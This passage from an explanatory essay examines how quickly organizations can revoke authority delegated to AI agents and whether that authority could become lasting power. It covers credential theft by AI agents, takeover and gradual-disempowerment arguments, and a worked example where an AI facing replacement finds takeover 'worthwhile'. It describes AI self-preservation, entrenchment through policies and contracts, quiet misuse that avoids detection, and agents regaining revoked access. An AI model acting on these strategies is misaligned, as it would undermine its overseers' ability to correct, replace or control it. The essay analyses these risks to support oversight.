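The industry is therefore relying more on expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to shorten the maximum life of public website certificates in steps:

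| From 15 March | Maximum life | Average time left after a theft at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The last column assumes that the certificate has the longest life allowed and that the victim's browser never learns of the revocation. Even 23 days would give a thief plenty of time. By 2029, shorter lives will also require at least eight renewals a year, which most organizations will have to automate. A thief who still controls the website's server may be able to renew the certificate too. The rules don't cover a company's private signing keys, such as the one the pump maker uses for orders.

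Revoking certificates also takes longer when services depend on them. In July 2024, the certificate authority DigiCert found that it had issued about 83,000 certificates without properly checking who controlled the web addresses. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke them. One customer, the payments company Alegeus, got a court order that temporarily stopped DigiCert from revoking its certificates, and DigiCert gave some other customers several more days because their services were critical. The delay probably did little harm because nobody had stolen these certificates, but a thief would have had the same extra days to use them.

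### What the holder leaves behind

Agavriloae showed that an AWS key could still create new credentials in the four seconds after it was deleted. A person would struggle to do anything useful in that time, but a program can have the command ready and send it as soon as it detects the deletion. The new credentials keep working after the old key stops.

The thief who stole METR's model key had also added a key for getting back into the server where the model key was stored, so cancelling only the model key would have left the server open to the thief. METR shut the server down, replaced every credential on it and wiped the laptop of the researcher who had set up the server. OpenAI had more trouble cutting off access in July 2026, when its agents regained administrator access to its package service after the company had revoked their credentials.

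In October 2026, a group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state used credentials stolen from ConnectWise, which supplies software to other companies' IT departments. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports more than 200 sign-ins to customers' systems in under four minutes, using four credentials. In one customer's directory, a ConnectWise application gave itself the top administrator role. The intruders also added new credentials that would not expire until 2028.

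ConnectWise could withdraw its own four credentials centrally, but that would not necessarily delete secrets the intruders had added to a customer's directory. Each affected customer had to look for those secrets. The company suspended three of its services as a precaution and expected to need several days to restore them. The security firm Huntress had confirmed unauthorized sign-ins at 162 customers by 16 October and found more than 300 successful sign-ins a day later, so the list of places to clean up was still growing.

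### An intrusion that took five minutes

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft described an AI agent that searched public code on GitHub, found an application's leaked credential and signed in as that application. It then began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a service where companies store secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article by GitGuardian, says the agent began taking data five minutes after it started searching. When one batch of requests failed, the agent corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

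Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the case was a single observation, not an average. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes a case reported by Google in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. In another attack, the group behind the ConnectWise intrusion took just under three hours to gain privileged access.

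If a Google API key kept working for 16 minutes after deletion, it would outlast the five-minute theft even if its owner deleted it the moment the search began. A one-hour token could last twelve times as long as the theft. Revocation within five seconds would be fast enough, but only if software also detected the misuse and decided to revoke the credential. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a hypothetical security team that meets its target of acknowledging an alert within five minutes but starts investigating after the data has been taken. The agent in the five-minute theft was also taking other secrets, so its victim would have had to replace all of those too.

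The victim may have had far more than five minutes to prevent this, because the five minutes are counted from the start of the agent's search, when the credential was already public. If it resembled the credentials GitGuardian retested, its owner could have cancelled it months or years earlier.

Agents that work this fast are also easier to notice. ARTEX, an open-source security-testing program that several hacking groups have adopted, does not hide its bursts of requests by default. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed" but warns that later ones may be quieter. An agent that already has a company's permission to make payments does not need to act quickly.

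If software revoked access automatically, no one would have to wait for a person to do it, but false alarms would stop legitimate work. If the pump maker's system checked the agent 1,000 times a day and was wrong once in 10,000 checks, it would shut the agent out by mistake about every ten days. The company might accept that if staff could restore access within minutes. It could also suspend only the agent's permission to pay and let it keep reading stock levels.

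The Eurasia Review essay favors having the system that holds the data refuse any request outside the agent's assignment, without first determining whether anyone is attacking. The agent would then never have access beyond its assignment, so nobody would have to revoke such access in an emergency.

### How soon the pump maker could take each kind of authority back

Once it has decided to act, the pump maker might expect roughly the following, judging by these measurements and cases:

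| Time or cost | Authority | What can make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | An agent's own account on one system that checks every request | Jobs already running, or other accounts the agent created |
| Minutes to hours | Tokens, cached permissions and keys that many servers check | Services that never receive the notice |
| Days or weeks | A key that many programs share, or suppliers' legal right to rely on the agent | Missing records of who uses or relies on it |
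| Only at great cost | A signing key that many customers accept, or an agent that runs work nobody else can do | Customers who can't update, or staff who have left |

Authority over people is hard to place in the table because it can stop working at different times for different people. The pump maker can send one message telling all its warehouse staff to stop following the agent's instructions, and most of them will probably comply as soon as they read it. A driver who left an hour earlier on the agent's orders may not see the message until he has delivered the load.

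Withdrawing the same kind of authority can become more disruptive as a company comes to depend on it. In January, closing the purchasing agent's account would have meant a little more typing for the employee who checked its draft orders. By December, the company could still close the account in seconds, but somebody would have to find the next day's castings, and the agent might have the only record of which foundry had promised them.

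## Whether delegated authority could become lasting power

Some writers on AI risk fear that what happened to the pump maker by December could happen to a whole economy. People would still have the right to overrule AI systems, but doing so would disrupt so much that they never would. The strongest case for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies and governments delegate many rights to AI systems, because each one saves time or money.
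2. Rights that people granted separately combine into abilities that nobody meant to grant.
3. Legitimate use of a right meets little resistance.
4. Institutions come to depend on the systems, so withdrawing the rights becomes costly.
5. AI systems could therefore hold decisive influence before any open conflict begins.

AI systems have decisive influence, as the term is used here, if their choices settle most important matters and people can't change that without sacrificing more than they are willing to.

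### How well the premises hold

Wide delegation is the best supported of these claims, at least in software. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026. But agents still spent little on purchases, and experience at software companies is a poor guide to what authority courts, ministries or armies will delegate.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that delegation will spread smoothly. He expects people to organize against it, countries to adopt AI at different speeds, and some individuals to resist because they feel pushed.

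Rights clearly combine inside one company, as the purchasing agent's did, but they don't combine automatically between institutions. The pump maker's agent, which can place orders, and the bank's agent, which can release payments, could misuse those rights together only if they worked towards the same end. Copies of one model might work towards the same end without communicating. Bales adds that an alliance between AI systems would depend partly on what people could offer them instead, and on whether the systems could make agreements more easily with each other than with humans.

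People usually carry out routine instructions without much thought or resistance. They are more likely to call someone to check an instruction that would visibly shift power. The premise of low resistance therefore supports a scenario of many small gains in power much better than one of a single large gain.

Dependence protects an AI system only up to a point. The pump maker would replace its agent once the misuse cost more than the disruption of replacing it, though it might tolerate more misuse if the harm was hard to see or fell on somebody else. It could also depend on AI in general without depending on any particular system. If a competing agent could take over within a week, the company might never go back to human buyers, but the current agent would have little power over it.

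So the premises make it plausible that AI systems will have a lot of influence that is inconvenient to remove. Whether that influence becomes decisive depends on how much the systems act together and how hard they are to replace. The argument also leaves open whether the systems would use their influence against anyone.

### What an AI system would gain from a takeover

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system might have similar scruples, and Thorstad thinks anyone who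 predicts a catastrophe has to argue that it won't have them.

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out what a deliberate takeover would require. The AI system must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and it must consider takeover as one of those plans. It must also care about results in the world over a long enough period. For example, taking over the world doesn't help a system that only has to fetch coffee within five minutes if the takeover would take longer than that.

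Its incentives must favour takeover too. These depend on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much the system values success, how bad failure would be, how strongly it objects to steps such as lying, and how good its best peaceful alternative is. Carlsmith doesn't put this into a formula, but a simple version would be that an attempt is worthwhile for the system when

p × S + (1 − p) × F − I > B

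where p is the chance of success, S the value of success, F the value of failure, I the weight of its objections to the steps involved, and B the value of the best peaceful alternative.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk assume that a takeover would be very easy, by many different routes. If an AI is almost certain to succeed by any of these routes, the consequences of failure hardly matter to its decision, and it can avoid any route it objects to. If success is less likely, or only a few routes are open, every factor in the decision matters. He admits that his own 2021 report gave these trade-offs too little attention.

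Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, argues that an AI system with unusual goals would usually do better by trading, compromising and getting rich within the law than by fighting. Fighting wastes resources and may fail, and rival AI systems could stand in the way. If humans were weak enough to defeat easily, they would also be less of an obstacle, so the AI would gain less by defeating them. Barnett has put the chance of a catastrophic takeover within about 50 years at perhaps 10%, and thinks it may be considerably higher in the very long run.

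His critics reply that an AI system may expect its developer to replace it soon, in which case it has to use any advantage quickly or lose it. A system that expected to control vast resources after a fight could also see the losses from fighting as trivial. Lawful conduct can still do terrible harm, for example if AI systems persuaded a legislature to permit ruinous pollution.

If Barnett is right, AI systems are less likely to seize power suddenly and more likely to accumulate authority slowly. An ambitious AI system could lawfully earn permissions, sign contracts and become useful, and it would presumably do so if that were easier than fighting. Barnett has far fewer objections to AI systems that gain power through legal rights and voluntary trade than to ones that seize it.

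*Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that AI systems might ask for the right to own property and make contracts, and that people would probably see the request as a sign of danger. A system with enough delegated authority might not have to ask, because it could already direct how other people's property is used.

### Losing influence without a plot

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to take part in order to thrive. As AI systems become cheaper and better at most jobs, that need weakens. A state that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them, and each loss of influence makes the next harder to resist.

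*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people might keep formal authority through this process but lose real influence. Each decision to delegate could be reasonable, but together these decisions could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. The paper calls the disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of recovering their influence. The pump maker would be far from that point even if its manager approved everything the agent proposed, because the company could still hire someone who knew how to buy castings.

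Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. When wages disappear, people who own capital will still receive income from it, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. Those who hold formal power over the state will want to keep it, and if their AI advisers are truthful, they will see the danger coming. He therefore expects power to end up with a small group of people, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He guesses that all humans losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

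Davidson's argument relies heavily on owners keeping control of what they own. But the shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad kept their dividends while the managers chose the board. If AI systems ran most investment funds, the owners could similarly have an income and a vote but know too little to use the vote well. A truthful adviser would help, provided the owners consulted it and believed it.

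Even if everyone had a good AI adviser, and those advisers kept improving, individuals could still lose ground to corporations. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that a corporation's AI systems can share information and work towards one aim, while individuals' assistants serve people who want different things.

Davidson also tries to build the best version of the argument he criticizes. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, who increasingly choose assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who insist on truthful AI use less of it, so they become a shrinking minority. He finds this more convincing than he expected, but he thinks mild misalignment might not last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on fixing it.

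Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that would slow it, such as public opposition. This is a fair criticism of a forecast in which society slides towards disaster without much resistance. But much past resistance worked because somebody needed the people who resisted. A strike at the pump maker's warehouse stops deliveries today, but it wouldn't if machines loaded the lorries.

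*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about even without directly controlling AI systems. The purchasing manager, for example, doesn't need to choose every bearing, as long as the factory gets good ones and she can replace the agent when it buys bad ones. Davidson goes further and thinks refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

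The disagreement about when to respond is harder to settle. Davidson suggests that people can respond to gradual disempowerment as it appears, when they will understand it better and have stronger AI to help. But if they grow more dependent on AI in the meantime, responding will be harder, so waiting makes sense only if they learn faster than they become dependent.

### A leader who no longer needs people to obey

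AI systems could also give lasting power to a person. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that every ruler now depends on officials and soldiers who may refuse orders, and that replacing them with AI would remove this check. A leader with formal command over the AI systems could exploit this.

Suppose a president's plan to stay in office illegally needs 100 officials to keep quiet, and each independently has a 3% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.97^100, or about 5%. If AI systems that never expose anything replaced 90 of the officials, that chance would rise to 0.97^10, or about 74%. The numbers are invented, but the plan becomes more likely to stay secret because fewer people can refuse to go along with it, even though the president's formal powers haven't changed.

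AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders if their developers trained them to. Someone would have to decide which orders count as unlawful, and whoever could change that training would have much of the power the officials used to have.

One participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* warns that a leader who used AI to seize power might not keep it. The leader would have to trust the AI systems to carry out the coup, and could not easily have people keep them in check at the same time. A human-led coup might therefore make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power. If so, a safeguard against either a human-led coup or an AI takeover would also protect against the other.

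### Using authority against the people who gave it

The main argument against delegated authority becoming lasting power is that it lasts only while others recognize it, and they have a reason to stop if an agent uses it against them. DigiNotar's keys became useless once browser makers stopped accepting them, and the purchasing agent would lose its account if the pump maker found out it had rented a data centre on the company's credit.

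Recognition can also collapse quickly. Jedlička describes how a bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A report that a widely used AI system had acted against one client could similarly lead thousands of others to suspend it within a day, whether or not the report was true. A system with authority in many institutions would therefore have more to lose from being caught once. But a hospital that couldn't treat patients without the system might delay suspending it, and if most clients were equally dependent, the collapse might never happen.

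The strength of this argument depends on how the AI system uses its authority. It could use all of it in one decisive act, and losing recognition afterwards wouldn't matter if the act had already produced something that didn't depend on that recognition. The Bangladesh Bank thieves lost their access at once but still kept about $65 million, though that was far too little for lasting control of anything large. To gain such control, an AI system would need to seize something that people couldn't take back, and it would have only one attempt.

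An AI system that uses its authority quietly can avoid losing it, because nobody has a reason to withdraw recognition. The purchasing agent could favour one foundry for years if the foundry's prices stayed reasonable. To stay unnoticed, the agent has to keep doing its job well and ask only for things a purchasing agent might plausibly want. People can tolerate a good deal of such influence, as they do with a senior official who always gets her preferred wording into a report. But if many AI systems favoured the same outcomes in hiring, lending and news, their combined influence could be large even if no single decision looked odd.

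An AI system could also use temporary authority to obtain something harder to remove. At the pump maker, this might happen in several ways:

| What the agent does | What the company gets | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a policy that requires its own review of every new supplier | A new rule | A management decision to change the policy |
| Recommends a purchasing manager who rarely questions it | An appointment | A dismissal, and somebody who sees the need for one |
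| Negotiates a ten-year supply contract that only its own software can manage | An obligation to an outsider | The supplier's consent or a large payment |
| Moves money into a company whose director follows its advice | Property in someone else's name | A court case |

None of these is permanent. The company in the last row depends on its director, the bank and the courts. But after conversion, several people have to act to remove the AI system's influence, instead of one administrator, and they may disagree or not know about each other.

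Small changes that make an agent harder to remove add up over time. If an agent has a 10% chance each year of losing its position, it has about a 35% chance of keeping it for ten years (0.9^10). If new rules and contracts cut the yearly chance of loss to 2%, its chance of keeping the position for ten years rises to about 82%. This can happen without the agent becoming more capable or disobeying an instruction.

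The argument for lasting power is therefore strongest at the conversion step, which is also where people have the best chance to intervene. Policies, appointments and long contracts usually need somebody's signature, and there are far fewer of them than orders for parts. A company could let its agent buy parts without review but exclude it from any decision about its own permissions, supervisors or replacement. This restriction would help less if the people making those decisions relied on another copy of the same model.

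### The same model in two positions

Suppose a developer has deployed two identical copies of a highly capable AI model, equally good at planning and hacking. The first started last week and can only draft orders for the pump maker. The second has worked for five years in banks, ministries, hospitals and power companies, where it approves payments, writes rules and advises the people who supervise it.

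The new copy would have to break into systems, persuade strangers or steal credentials, and any of these could expose it. The integrated copy already has valid access and a reputation that makes people believe it, and it knows each institution's weaknesses and who would notice what. It would be much more likely to succeed, but it may have less reason to try because it already gets much of what it wants.

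The inequality from Carlsmith's factors shows how these effects combine. In this invented example, success is worth 100 to the model, failure is worth −20, and its objections to the necessary steps count for 5:

| | Chance of success | Value of attempting | Best peaceful alternative | Attempt worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New copy | 0.1% | −24.9 | 2 | No |
| Integrated copy | 50% | 35 | 60 | No |
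| Integrated copy, told it will be replaced | 50% | 35 | 10 | Yes |
| Same, after losing key permissions | 20% | −1 | 10 | No |

The integrated copy is most dangerous after people announce that they will replace it but before they reduce its access. Removing its permissions before the announcement would be safer, although a capable model might guess that it was about to be replaced. Barnett's objection is strongest in the second row, where cooperation brings large benefits, and much weaker in the third, where the peaceful alternative is about to disappear.

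All this assumes that the model weighs outcomes this way and has goals that extend beyond its own replacement. A model without long-term goals would have no such reason to act, whatever its position.

Bales distinguishes several kinds of human disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people, and on some accounts even unused power counts, so the integrated copy might already dominate people in that sense. Incapacitation means that people can no longer get food, shelter or a decent life, and disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer shapes civilization. Bales argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. Five years of useful work by the copy in several institutions would be a large step towards disenfranchisement but wouldn't complete it by itself.

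### Evidence that would separate the views

Researchers could test Barnett's claim fairly directly by giving a model a task with one permitted route and one forbidden route, then varying how much the permitted route rewards the model and how likely they are to catch it taking the forbidden one. If models reliably gave up the forbidden route as the permitted one improved, that would support Barnett's view. The intrusion at Hugging Face is some evidence against him, but many of the agents involved had tasks they couldn't complete honestly, so their peaceful alternative offered them almost nothing.

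Detecting gradual disempowerment requires a different kind of evidence, because every system involved might behave well by its own standards. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win business while their work reflects values that people working alone wouldn't have endorsed, important work could drift away from human values. Researchers could look for this by giving the same loan applications or planning disputes to assisted and unassisted teams, then tracking which kind of team employers kept. Different decisions alone wouldn't show that values had drifted, since the assisted teams might have made fewer mistakes.

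Dependence is easier to measure. A hospital or bank could work without its AI systems for two days each year and record what the exercise cost. If the cost rose every year even after staff had practised, withdrawing the systems would be getting harder, as the argument predicts. If the cost stayed flat, Davidson's advice to respond later would look safer. Jedlička's view would gain support from cases in which public opposition led humans to take decisions back from AI systems that were working well, not only from ones that had failed.

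The main indicators of coup risk are who can give orders to AI systems in armies and ministries, who can change the rules for refusing those orders, and whether the same people can do both. Tests could show whether the systems refuse an unlawful order from a commander with valid credentials.

The hardest case is an AI system that behaves perfectly while it waits for a chance to misuse its authority, because its everyday work would look the same as an honest system's. Its attempts to make itself harder to remove might still be detectable. An auditor at the pump maker could list every rule, appointment and contract from the past year that made the agent harder to replace, and count how many the agent had proposed.
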